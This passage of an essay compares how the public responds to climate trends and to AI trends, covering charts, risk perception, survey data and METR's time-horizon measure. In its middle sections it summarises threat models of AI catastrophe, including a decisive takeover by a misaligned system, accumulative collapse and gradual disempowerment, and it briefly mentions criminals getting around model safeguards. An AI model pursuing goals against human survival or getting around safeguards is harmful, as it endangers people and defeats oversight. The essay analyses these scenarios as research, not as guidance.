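Liu, Snell and colleagues think that yes-or-no data create an illusion of a sudden shift. To see how this could happen, suppose a lake freezes whenever the winter averages below 0 °C, and winters vary around the norm with a standard deviation of 2 °C. If the norm rises steadily from −2 °C to 2 °C over 80 years, the chance of ice falls from 84% to 16%, with no jump in any year. But a chart of the lake's history will have mostly frozen winters at one end and mostly unfrozen ones at the other, so people may be tempted to look for the year when the lake "stopped freezing".

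In one experiment, researchers asked 392 people whether they could see such a turning point. Of those who saw the lake chart, 73% said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, and the lake group agreed more about when it happened. In both groups, people who saw a turning point also rated the impact of climate change higher. The illusion may have caused the higher ratings, but people who already thought the impact was severe might also have been more likely to see a turning point.

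The two charts differ in content as well as shape, since one records the loss of something the town enjoyed and the other records a rise in a number. *Informing the Boiling Frog* acknowledges that emotional connection and reduced mental effort could also contribute. A cleaner test would use a yes-or-no chart of something nobody cares about, such as whether the winter average was above −1 °C. If people still rated the impact higher, the yes-or-no format would explain the difference.

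People who saw the plain temperature curve still rated the impact at 6.6 out of 10, less than a point below the others, so the results don't show that such curves fail badly, though they are often described that way. Every group saw a chart, so we can't tell how much of that rating came from the curve, but the reaction was far from apathetic. The experiment also measured people's judgments just after they saw 80 years compressed into one chart. Someone who lives through those years sees one winter at a time, and their baseline for what is normal shifts along the way. The researchers leave open whether charts like these lead anyone to act.

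The lake chart suggests that incidents and trends differ less than they first appear to. Each winter without ice is a small event that a resident could remember, and a series of such winters is a trend. But Jennifer Marlon, who studies climate communication at Yale, told Grist that yes-or-no charts could convey urgency but tend to sacrifice complexity and richness in the data. A similar chart for AI, such as one showing which exams a model can pass, would have the same drawback.

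### Gradual dangers and gradual evidence

In the tale, the warming water is both what kills the frog and the only sign that anything is wrong. In real cases, the cause of harm and the sign of it can be different things. Some dangers cause harm gradually, but others would strike suddenly, even though the evidence for them builds up slowly.

Suppose an engineer finds that slightly more water seeps through a dam each year. The village below stays dry for thirty years, then floods in an hour. If the villagers ignored the danger, it was probably because a seepage figure means little to anyone who doesn't know how dams fail and has no particular reason to trust the engineer. They couldn't have gotten used to rising water, because none reached them before the flood.

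Much of climate change is gradual. Hot summers get hotter, and people feel worse in them even when they have stopped saying so. Whether AI risk is gradual depends on which danger people have in mind. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could lead to human extinction or irreversible decline. The decisive hypothesis is that catastrophe comes abruptly, for example because an AI system far more capable than people pursues a goal that conflicts with their survival. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes it to collapse. Kasirzadeh calls the second a boiling frog scenario and compares it to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor.

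Her example is set in 2040. By then AI has polluted public debate with fabricated material, governments watch their citizens constantly, criminals break into homes through household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People have survived all of this. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents, markets crash, and countries cannot coordinate a response because they no longer trust each other or their own institutions.

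So even the accumulative scenario ends suddenly. Someone in 2039 who judged the danger by the harm so far would underestimate it, even if they remembered life in 2020 perfectly. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that so many interacting harms would be impractical to track. She replies that the complexity is real and calls for a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share signs of approaching thresholds, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole system. For decisive risks, she recommends centralised controls closer to those on nuclear weapons.

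In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that small improvements in AI could be enough to erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any triggering event. As machines take over human labour and thinking, these systems depend less on people, and voting and consumer choice lose some of their force. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes their summary, which attributes the loss mainly to "more competitive machine alternatives to humans" in almost every role in society. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. A hospital might replace its schedulers, then its accountants, then some of its managers, each time to cut costs.

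Of the AI scenarios, this one fits the boiling frog story best, since there may never be a day when anything dramatic happens. It is still a hypothesis. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both this scenario and Kasirzadeh's, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted AI progress.

Some experimental evidence bears on one small part of this. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the largest, one group solved fraction problems with an AI assistant that could supply the answers, and another group worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 71% of them, compared with 77% for the others. They also skipped slightly more (10% against 7%), but that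 difference could easily be chance. In a smaller experiment on reading comprehension, the AI group solved fewer problems (76% against 89%) and skipped more (8% against 1%).

The paper compares reliance on AI to the boiling frog, because each request for help feels harmless while the effects may add up. It also proposes a mechanism much like a shifting baseline. People who use an assistant may come to expect tasks to take seconds, so working unaided feels harder than it used to. But the sessions lasted only 10 to 15 minutes and the test came right afterwards, so the results show that brief AI use can reduce performance immediately, not that the loss builds up over months or that people fail to notice it. The researchers say the effect might fade with daily use.

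METR's chart of time horizons is more like the dam, at least for people who worry about a sudden catastrophe. A model that can finish a twelve-hour task does no harm just by having that ability, so the rising line doesn't measure any harm that people could get used to. This makes the frog a poor explanation for any gap between public responses to AI's trends and to warming. Warming is far slower, so if slowness were the main obstacle, AI's trends should be easier to notice. A more likely obstacle is that people can feel a hot day, but need an argument, or trust in whoever makes it, to connect a longer time horizon to a danger.

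The distinction also matters for charts. The lake chart can make a danger that grew steadily look like a sudden change. A smooth chart of the dam's seepage could mislead in the opposite direction, because readers can easily assume the damage will rise as smoothly as the line.

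## What moves public concern about climate change

Public opinion on climate change follows the temperature record only loosely, although people who compare climate change with AI often assume that the public has taken in the warming trend but not the trends in AI. In the United States, party politics seems to explain more of the pattern in opinion than either the warming trend or the weather, and disasters have had small and inconsistent effects.

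### Learning from experience and from description

People can learn about a risk from a description or from their own experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) illustrate the difference with vaccination in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. Parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child may rely on a description, such as the statistic that about 1 in 14,000 children has a seizure afterwards. Their doctor knows the same figure but can also draw on the experience of vaccinating many children without trouble.

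To see whether the difference matters, the researchers gave 100 students in Haifa, Israel, choices between pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The other half saw a button for each gamble. Every press showed a random outcome of that gamble, and students could press as often as they liked before choosing which one to play for money.

One of the six problems resembled buying insurance. Students could lose 3 points for certain, or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, since 10% of 32 is 3.2. Of the students who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned from the buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. The difference was always in the direction we would expect if people who learn from experience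 give rare outcomes too little weight.

Part of the reason is that students typically pressed the buttons only 15 times per problem, so many saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied, or never. All 12 students who saw the 32-point loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Students also seemed to give more weight to their most recent presses. The second half of a student's presses correctly predicted 75% of choices, while the first half predicted only 59%.

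Critics have suggested that the students judged sensibly from what they saw, but saw too little. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that this sampling error doesn't fully explain the bias. The dispute matters less for public opinion, because on either account people who have never seen a flood will tend to take floods too lightly.

### A flood with a 5% yearly chance

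If a river town has a 5% chance of flooding each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years, its chance of going ten years without a flood is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Among a hundred such towns, each with its own weather, about 60 would have had no flood in the past decade, and about five would have had one in the past year.

Suppose residents revise their estimate of flood risk every year, moving it a fifth of the way towards 100% after a flood or towards 0% after a dry year. If they start with the correct 5%, a flood raises their estimate to 24%. Each dry year then lowers it by a fifth, so it returns to about 5% after seven dry years and falls below 3% after ten. The figure of a fifth is invented, but any rule that favours recent years gives the same general pattern, in which most people underestimate the danger most of the time and a few greatly overestimate it just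 after a flood.

Experience is an even worse guide to whether the danger is growing. If warming doubled the yearly chance of a flood to 10%, about 35 of the hundred towns would still go ten years without one. A resident who saw exactly one flood in those ten years couldn't tell whether the yearly risk was 5% or 10%. Someone has to count floods across many towns or decades to notice the doubling, and everyone else learns about it from a description.

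### Why Weber thought warming did not scare people

Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, used this research to explain why the public worried less about global warming than climate scientists did. She argued that worry motivates people to act against a risk more than analysis does, and that neither experience nor description was producing much worry. Obvious and serious harm from warming was still rare in many regions, so experience gave most people little reason for alarm. They knew about warming mainly from descriptions, which were abstract, statistical and about the distant future.

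The point about descriptions doesn't follow from the button experiment, in which the students who read the odds gave the rare loss more weight. If reading about unlikely disasters always had that effect, people who knew about climate change only from reports would worry too much. Weber recognises that people sometimes exaggerate small risks they read about and sometimes ignore them, for example when they turn down subsidised flood insurance. She suggests that which happens may depend on how much dread the hazard arouses, but offers this as a hypothesis for others to test. So her explanation depends on climate statistics arousing little dread, as well as on people learning about the climate second-hand.

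Weber also warned that making people worry more about the climate could make them worry less about other risks, an effect she calls a finite pool of worry. In an experiment she describes, Argentine farmers rated their worries before and after receiving an unfavourable seasonal forecast. Their worry about climate rose, but their worry about politics fell, although the political risk hadn't changed.

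Her account predicts that concern will jump when a catastrophe happens, provided that people connect it with global warming. In April 2026, 46% of Americans said they had personally experienced the effects of global warming, according to *Climate Change in the American Mind*, a survey that Yale and George Mason universities run (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026).

### Warm days and hot years

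Even one day's weather seems to affect concern about climate change. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some People's Climate Beliefs Shift With Weather* describes three studies that Li, Johnson and Zaval published in 2011, with about 1,200 people in the United States and Australia. Those who thought the day was warmer than usual believed more strongly in global warming, and worried about it more, than those who thought it was colder. In one study, people could give part of their $8 payment to a climate charity. Those who felt the day was warm gave about $2 on average, compared with 48 cents from those who felt it was cold.

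After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that how warm the day seemed had nearly two-thirds as much influence on belief in global warming as political affiliation. That effect is surprisingly large, and some of it may arise because people who already believe in global warming are quicker to call a day warm. The researchers used a statistical method intended to address this problem, and most participants correctly judged whether the day was unusual.

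Five later studies, in *How warm days increase belief in global warming*, found evidence that people judge global warming by today's temperature instead of global climate patterns, even though one day's weather is almost no evidence about the global climate. This is an example of attribute substitution, in which people judge a hard question by information that is easier to get but less relevant. An unusually warm day also led people to overestimate how often such days had happened before, which strengthened their belief in warming.

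*How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 papers on weather and climate opinion. Several found that recent heat raised concern about climate change or belief in it, but that the effect was fairly small and faded as the weather cooled.

Studies of longer warm periods are more relevant to whether the public responds to a trend, but their results conflict. The largest American study in the review used 348,500 survey responses from 1999 to 2017 and found slightly more worry in states with higher average yearly temperatures. Three other studies linked ten-year trends in summer temperature to the belief that people are causing global warming. Several others found that longer-term temperatures had little or no effect.

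The few studies that followed opinion as temperatures changed mostly found little or no effect. Monthly temperatures did not predict changes in American opinion over two and a half years between 2008 and 2011, and barely did so in a large panel from 2010 to 2014. Following opinion over time makes it easier to separate the effect of weather from lasting differences between places. But a few years is a short time in which to detect a response to gradual warming, so these studies could easily have missed a slow effect.

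### Disasters

If incidents influence opinion more than trends do, floods and hurricanes should show it most clearly. The results in the review depend a lot on how researchers measured experience. Of 32 papers that asked people whether they had experienced extreme or unusual weather, or the effects of climate change, 27 found a link with climate opinion. Studies that relied on weather records or damage reports found much less evidence of a link. One reason is that people who already worry about climate change are more likely to think they have experienced it. A homeowner with a flooded cellar might blame climate change or a blocked drain, depending on what she already believed.

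Studies of particular disasters disagree too. Several British studies found that flooding affected climate opinion, but an earlier one did not. A flood in Boulder, Colorado, and a drought in the American Midwest had no detectable effect, while exposure to a hurricane in New Jersey predicted support for candidates who favoured climate action. In four American communities hit by tornadoes or wildfires, living closer to the damage did not predict opinion, but feeling harmed by the disaster did.

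Later research is not much clearer. According to the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Howe's more recent work found limited and inconsistent effects, mostly on basic awareness. *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change*, an American study, also reports that many papers find an effect and many find none. So the climate evidence only weakly supports the idea that the public reacts strongly to incidents, at least when the incident is bad weather.

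### Whether people connect the weather with the climate

Weber's condition, that people have to blame global warming for a disaster, might explain the mixed results. Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, using a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries. Participants rated how much climate change had worsened the impact of events such as heatwaves and floods in their country over recent decades, and the average was 3.80 on a scale from 1 to 5. They also rated their support for five climate policies, including higher taxes on fossil fuels and more public transport.

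The researchers then estimated the share of each country's population exposed to seven kinds of extreme weather in an average year. For five kinds, greater exposure did not predict more support for climate policy. Support was higher in countries with more exposure to wildfires and lower in those with more exposure to heavy rain, but both results disappeared once the researchers accounted for land area and national levels of belief in climate change. But people who blamed climate change for extreme weather consistently supported climate policy more.

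This comparison favours people's explanations over their exposure for reasons that have little to do with psychology. Exposure had one value per country, so its effect rested on about 65 data points, whereas beliefs about the causes of weather differed among tens of thousands of people. The researchers also didn't know who had lived through a flood or a fire. Someone who says that climate change has made heatwaves worse has already expressed a belief in climate change, so their support for policies against it isn't surprising. Cologna and colleagues acknowledge that support for climate policy could lead people to blame climate change for bad weather.

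A fairer test of Weber's condition is whether exposure to extreme weather is more closely linked to policy support among people who blame climate change for it. This was true for heatwaves and tropical cyclones. But for river floods, droughts and wildfires, the link was stronger among people who blamed climate change least, perhaps because those who already blamed it had little room left to become more supportive. The study therefore doesn't show that experiencing extreme weather and blaming climate change for it reliably increases policy support.

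### Politicians, campaigners and the news

People can't tell what caused a flood by looking at a flooded street, so they often rely on others for an explanation. An elite cue is a signal from politicians, experts or company leaders that people use to form their own views. For example, a voter receives an elite cue when her party's leader blames a drought on global warming or calls global warming a hoax.

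In *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, Carmichael and Brulle (2017) studied why American concern about climate change rose and fell between 2002 and 2013. They combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure and compared five explanations: extreme weather, accurate scientific information, media coverage, elite cues, and campaigning for and against climate action. Elite cues, campaigning, the weather and the economy all affected concern. Media coverage did too, but it largely reflected elite cues and the economy. Scientific information had no effect.

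That last result is the closest to a direct test of whether publishing trends changes public opinion. It suggests that it doesn't, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a scientific report that few people read can't change many minds, even if it convinces everyone who reads it. People who were shown a warming curve in the frozen-lake experiment rated the impact of climate change fairly high.

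The statistical model is also fragile. It had only about 50 quarters of data for a large number of possible causes, and the two researchers warned that it probably fitted the data too closely. An earlier version, Brulle's *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, covered 2002 to 2010 and found that weather extremes had no effect, a conclusion that changed when the researchers added a few years of data and revised the model. State of the Planet (2012), a Columbia University news site, reports that the earlier analysis accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in concern, but with so few observations, a close fit is not strong evidence that the model identified the right causes.

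Elite cues and the economy came out as important both times, which is more reassuring. The economic result also fits Weber's finite pool of worry, since people who fear for their jobs may worry less about the climate. But politicians watch the polls, so some of the influence probably runs from voters to politicians.

State of the Planet also describes work by Fredrick Mayer, who argues that some shifts in public opinion happened because the public began hearing different stories about climate change. On this view, a story's effect depends partly on who tells it, and supporters of opposing parties may hear quite different stories.

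### Where American opinion stood in 2026

In Gallup's long-running series, American concern is well above where it was in the early 2010s but no longer clearly rising. In the Yale and George Mason series, worry is below an earlier high. Pew's series began only in 2016 and measures beliefs about what is causing warming, not worry. The Gallup figures below come from *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (Gallup, 2026), and the Pew figures come from *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026). The earlier highs for worry and present harm in the Yale and George Mason series come from Zhang's report for the news site Truthout, written after a summer of disasters.

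| Measure | Earlier readings | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worry "a great deal" (Gallup) | 25% in 2011, 46% in 2020 | 44% |
| Warming is mostly due to human activity (Pew) | 45% in 2016, 53% in 2022 | 48% |
| "Very worried" (Yale and George Mason) | 35% at an earlier high | 29% |
| Warming is harming Americans now (Yale and George Mason) | 55% at an earlier high | 47% |
| Hear about warming in the media at least monthly (Yale and George Mason) | 57% at the peak | 39% |

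Changes in public concern over the past year are small and mixed. The share of Americans who think global warming is happening fell from 72% in the autumn of 2025, according to NCSE's *Climate Change in the American Mind*, to 68% in April 2026. In Gallup's series, the share who expect warming to threaten their way of life fell from 48% to 45%, but the share who think the news underestimates the problem rose from 38% to 44%. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people, with a margin of error of 4 points according to UPI (2026), so some of these changes could be due to chance.

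Results from different survey series are hard to compare because the questions differ. In the same spring, 48% of Americans in Pew's survey attributed warming mainly to human activity, compared with 59% in the Yale and George Mason survey and 64% in Gallup's. Pew offered "not sure" and "no solid evidence" as answers, which probably drew some people away from the other options.

Like the tweets about unusual temperatures, the Yale and George Mason figures suggest that people can talk about a problem much less while worrying about it almost as much. The share who hear about global warming in the media every month fell by 18 points from the peak, and the share who hear people they know discuss it that often fell from 25% to 17%. The share who were at least somewhat worried fell only from 70% to 66%.

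### Temperature, events and party

Public concern about climate change has risen along with temperatures over several decades. In 1997, 25% of Americans told Gallup that global warming would threaten their way of life, compared with 45% in 2026. This rise would be expected if people gradually took in the warming trend, so it is some evidence against the claim that the public ignores trends altogether. But it would also be expected if the public followed politicians, teachers and journalists who had taken in the trend.

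Over shorter periods, concern doesn't match warming well. Gradual warming can't easily explain why the share of Americans who worried a great deal fell to 25% in 2011 and then reached 45% by 2017. Warm winters may explain some of the rise. Gallup points out that in 2012, 2016 and 2017, when most Americans reported an unusually warm winter, that share was at least 5 points higher than the year before. But that is only three winters, and the share has since stayed at 39% or more. It should have dropped back if people had only been reacting to recent mild weather.

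Party differences are the strongest evidence for politics. Gallup's averages for people who worry a great deal changed as follows:

| | 2009–2016 | Since 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 49% | 69% | +20 points |
| Independents | 29% | 45% | +16 points |
| Republicans | 15% | 11% | −4 points |

In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans attributed warming to human pollution. The figures are now 90% and 28%. Members of both parties can see the same temperature charts, and where they live doesn't differ nearly enough for local weather to explain why their opinions moved in opposite directions. Some of the divergence could come from people changing party, for example if Republicans who worried about the climate stopped calling themselves Republicans. Independents, who have no party line to follow, became much more worried, so the weather, the trend or the news may have had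 some effect.

Political events can also change what people expect to happen without changing their views of the science. Kennedy and Pula found that the share of Democrats who thought the world would not do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change rose from 51% in 2022 to 69% in 2026, after the Trump administration withdrew from international climate agreements and weakened emissions rules. The share who attributed warming to human activity barely changed, from 77% to 75%.

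American party politics can't explain opinion everywhere. Cologna and colleagues found majority support for climate policies in every country where they measured it. But the long opinion series that can be compared with the temperature record are American, and they suggest that politics has mattered most, the warming trend may have had a slow effect, and weather events have usually had a small one.

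This weakens the usual contrast with AI. If concern about AI turns out to depend on what politicians say and hardly at all on charts of what models can do, it will resemble concern about climate change, at least in the United States.

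## How AI's trends are measured and whether the public can read them

A chart can change people's minds only if they can read it and trust whoever drew it, and climate scientists have had much longer than AI researchers to work on both. Researchers have measured carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958, and it has risen from about 315 parts per million to more than 420. Thermometer records of global temperature go back to the mid-1800s, and several groups analyse them independently.

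The best-known trend in AI, METR's time horizon, covers models released since 2019 and is based on a few hundred tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's suggestion that the time-horizon chart could do for AI risk what the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record did for climate change. They point out that carbon dioxide is a physical quantity that an instrument can measure directly, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate that other researchers can criticise and improve.

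### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them, usually with about four attempts per task. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one engineer needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the task counts as one hour long. METR then has an AI agent try each task six times, and a program checks the results.

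Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. To summarise this in one number, METR fits a curve for each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and a larger β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t where p is one half. The left side is then zero, so log₂(t) = α/β.

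Suppose α is 3 and β is 0.5. The horizon at a 50% success rate is then 2 to the power of 6, or 64 minutes. This model would succeed at about 73% of 16-minute tasks and 27% of tasks that take a person just over four hours. Its horizon at an 80% success rate would be only about nine minutes, so the same model can sound impressive or mediocre depending on which success rate a headline uses.

The name is also easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long a model works alone, and METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being even on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed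 at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also compares models with a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and an experienced employee would probably finish the same work sooner.

### The latest values

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors, who introduced the measure, estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 figures, put growth since then at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The last row below comes from a report on METR's November update by the technology publication The Information, as relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

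| When | Leading model | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes | 7 months |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | about 3.6 months |
| November 2026 | Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | 3.6 months |

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) took up a large share of computing budgets. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

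Even people who follow the chart closely have guessed too low. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. A horizon of a working week is close to that upper figure, but the comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks by November.

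### How far to trust the number

METR's older tasks became too easy, and when a model passes nearly every task, the test can't show how much more it could do. In January METR (2026) acknowledged that its suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, and by May it warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but according to Faisal, the times humans need for them are mostly estimates. Measuring those times would mean paying several engineers to spend weeks on each task, which would be slow and expensive. The title of the update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes capabilities as both "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

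METR had no valid measurements of human times for 29% of the older tasks, so experts supplied the times. When ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend to include the uncertainty in human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. This possible bias has not been tested.

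Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with the scale. Tasks that take a person two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Models could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason why longer tasks should follow the pattern of the current ones.

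On this evidence, someone explaining the chart can more safely say that the horizon has been doubling every few months than give any particular number of hours.

A larger dispute is over how well the tasks represent real work. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data in 2025 had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours. It doesn't identify those 14, but most of the published tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests and machine learning exercises, which companies could deliberately train their models to do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, used internal figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks that people there give to AI. He calculated that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and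 41 times as long. He compared the company data with extrapolations, not with METR's own measurements of those models, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

Results from other tests on real work point in the same direction as his. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met its standard for an employee. METR's November update also included some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving on this kind of task too. Faisal reports that one model's designs reached "borderline above the bar",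 whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

The claim that "AI can do a week's work" is roughly true of software tasks that a program can check, where AI succeeds at week-long tasks about half the time. A reader who applies the claim to her own job will probably find that it doesn't match her experience, and may then distrust the whole chart.

### Counting incidents

The other common trend line is a count of harms. Volunteers and editors compile the AI Incident Database, mostly from news reports. The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in news articles. Stanford University's AI Index Report 2026 gives 362 documented incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024.

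These counts are easier to understand than a time horizon, but they depend on at least three things: how often AI causes harm, how much people use it, and how closely journalists watch it. If AI use doubled over the same year, incidents per use fell by 22% even though the count rose. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by dividing accidents by flights. No public body has a similar total for AI use, because the companies hold most of the data.

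The effect of press attention on incident databases is a particular problem for research on public concern. If people worry more about AI, editors have a reason to run more stories about its failures, and the databases grow. A researcher who then found that concern rises with the number of recorded incidents could mistake an effect of concern for its cause.

Delays and secrecy distort the counts in the other direction by leaving incidents out. A count made in July 2026 would have missed the June break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, which became public only in September. Simple totals also count a chatbot's embarrassing answer the same as a death.

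### Why neither is a thermometer

Global warming is a rise in temperature, so a temperature chart measures the problem itself. The chart doesn't fully measure harm, since a city with good sea walls suffers less from the same warming. But scientists can estimate with some precision how much warming carbon dioxide causes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C.

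Nobody has an equivalent figure for how much a doubling of the time horizon adds to the chance of a catastrophe. That chance also depends on what AI systems try to do, who can use them, and how well their safeguards work. If a company improved its controls enough, it could reduce the danger even while doubling its models' time horizon. Criminals could also increase the danger without any change in the time horizon, by finding a way around an existing model's safeguards.

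Incident counts, by contrast, record harm that has already happened, and a long run of small incidents is weak evidence about whether a much larger one is possible. AI researchers can therefore measure something that may lead to danger and roughly measure minor harm, but they can't reliably use either to estimate the risk that worries them most.

METR's chart leaves plenty of room for interpretation. Nguyen and Fithian report that it helped inspire calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders. They presume that it also convinced many people that AI would be a good investment.

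### Exponential growth bias

Even a perfect measure would be hard to read if it kept doubling, because people tend to underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the start of a growing series and asked them to estimate a later value. A series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 reaches about 22,000 five steps later, far more than most people expect. In several of the tests, about two thirds of the estimates were below a tenth of the right answer. People did worse when the growth was faster, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

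Lammers, Crusius and Gast found the same bias outside the laboratory in *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (2020). In March 2020, Americans tended to think of the virus's growth as linear. Instructions to avoid this mistake did help in these studies, leading people to expect faster growth and to support social distancing more. The two papers differ on how easily people can overcome the bias, and the later one is closer to AI because it concerned a real and frightening trend.

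Suppose AI's time horizon is one hour today, was half an hour seven months ago, and keeps doubling every seven months. Someone who draws a straight line through those two points will expect it to grow by only half an hour every seven months.

| Months from now | Horizon if it keeps doubling | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 7 | 2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 14 | 4 hours | 2 hours |
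| 21 | 8 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 28 | 16 hours | 3 hours |
| 36 | about 35 hours | about 3.6 hours |

The straight-line forecast is only half an hour too low after seven months, so the error is easy to miss, but after three years it is too low by a factor of almost ten. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 1,024 hours in three years, about half a year of full-time work, while a straight line through the last two points would give six hours.

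The same mistake barely distorts people's view of global temperature. The planet has warmed by roughly 0.2 °C per decade since the 1970s, so a straight line through the last few decades has been a reasonable forecast. This difference is a better reason than the shifting baseline to expect a wider gap between trends and public concern for AI than for climate, and it has nothing to do with stories. But it applies only to people who have seen some of the trend and try to extend it, and most people who have never heard of a time horizon aren't making a forecast.

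People can also overestimate growth. If the horizon stops doubling next year, a straight-line forecast could turn out closer than an exponential one. Cotra knew the growth was exponential but still guessed too low because it had sped up.

### Who vouches for the trend

Few people check global temperature data themselves. They rely on institutions, most importantly the IPCC, which was founded in 1988 and has 195 member governments. Its experts review the published research, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This process is slow and tends to produce cautious wording, but it makes it hard for governments to disown the conclusions later.

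The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and which grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contribute, and the advisory panel includes nominees from over 30 countries. The experts control the text, so they can publish much faster than the IPCC, but governments don't commit themselves to each sentence. The experts also have less agreement to report. The IPCC calls it "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet, whereas the AI report describes deep disagreement about how capable AI will become and how soon.

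The IPCC did not stop Democrats and Republicans from moving apart on climate change, so a stronger body for assessing AI might not prevent a similar split.

Americans also rate AI scientists below both climate scientists and scientists in general, according to a national survey described in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*. Adults judged each group's credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct errors, and benefit to society. AI scientists rated lower mainly on prudence, because people thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. The ratings did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, which counts against the idea that people were wary only because AI was new.

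The effect of this on warnings about AI is unclear, because a low score for prudence is different from a low score for honesty. Someone can believe an engineer who reports that models are becoming more powerful and still think he is reckless to build them. The survey also partly measured the concern that distrust is supposed to explain, since believing that AI research has unintended consequences is already a form of concern about AI.

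The ratings also differed less by party for AI than for climate science. Dror Walter, who led the study, concluded that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". People in both parties might therefore still listen to the same source of evidence.

### Progress the public cannot see

Many of the people who warn about AI work for the companies that build it, whereas climate scientists did not cause the warming they report. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that critics see either hypocrisy or marketing when these companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development.

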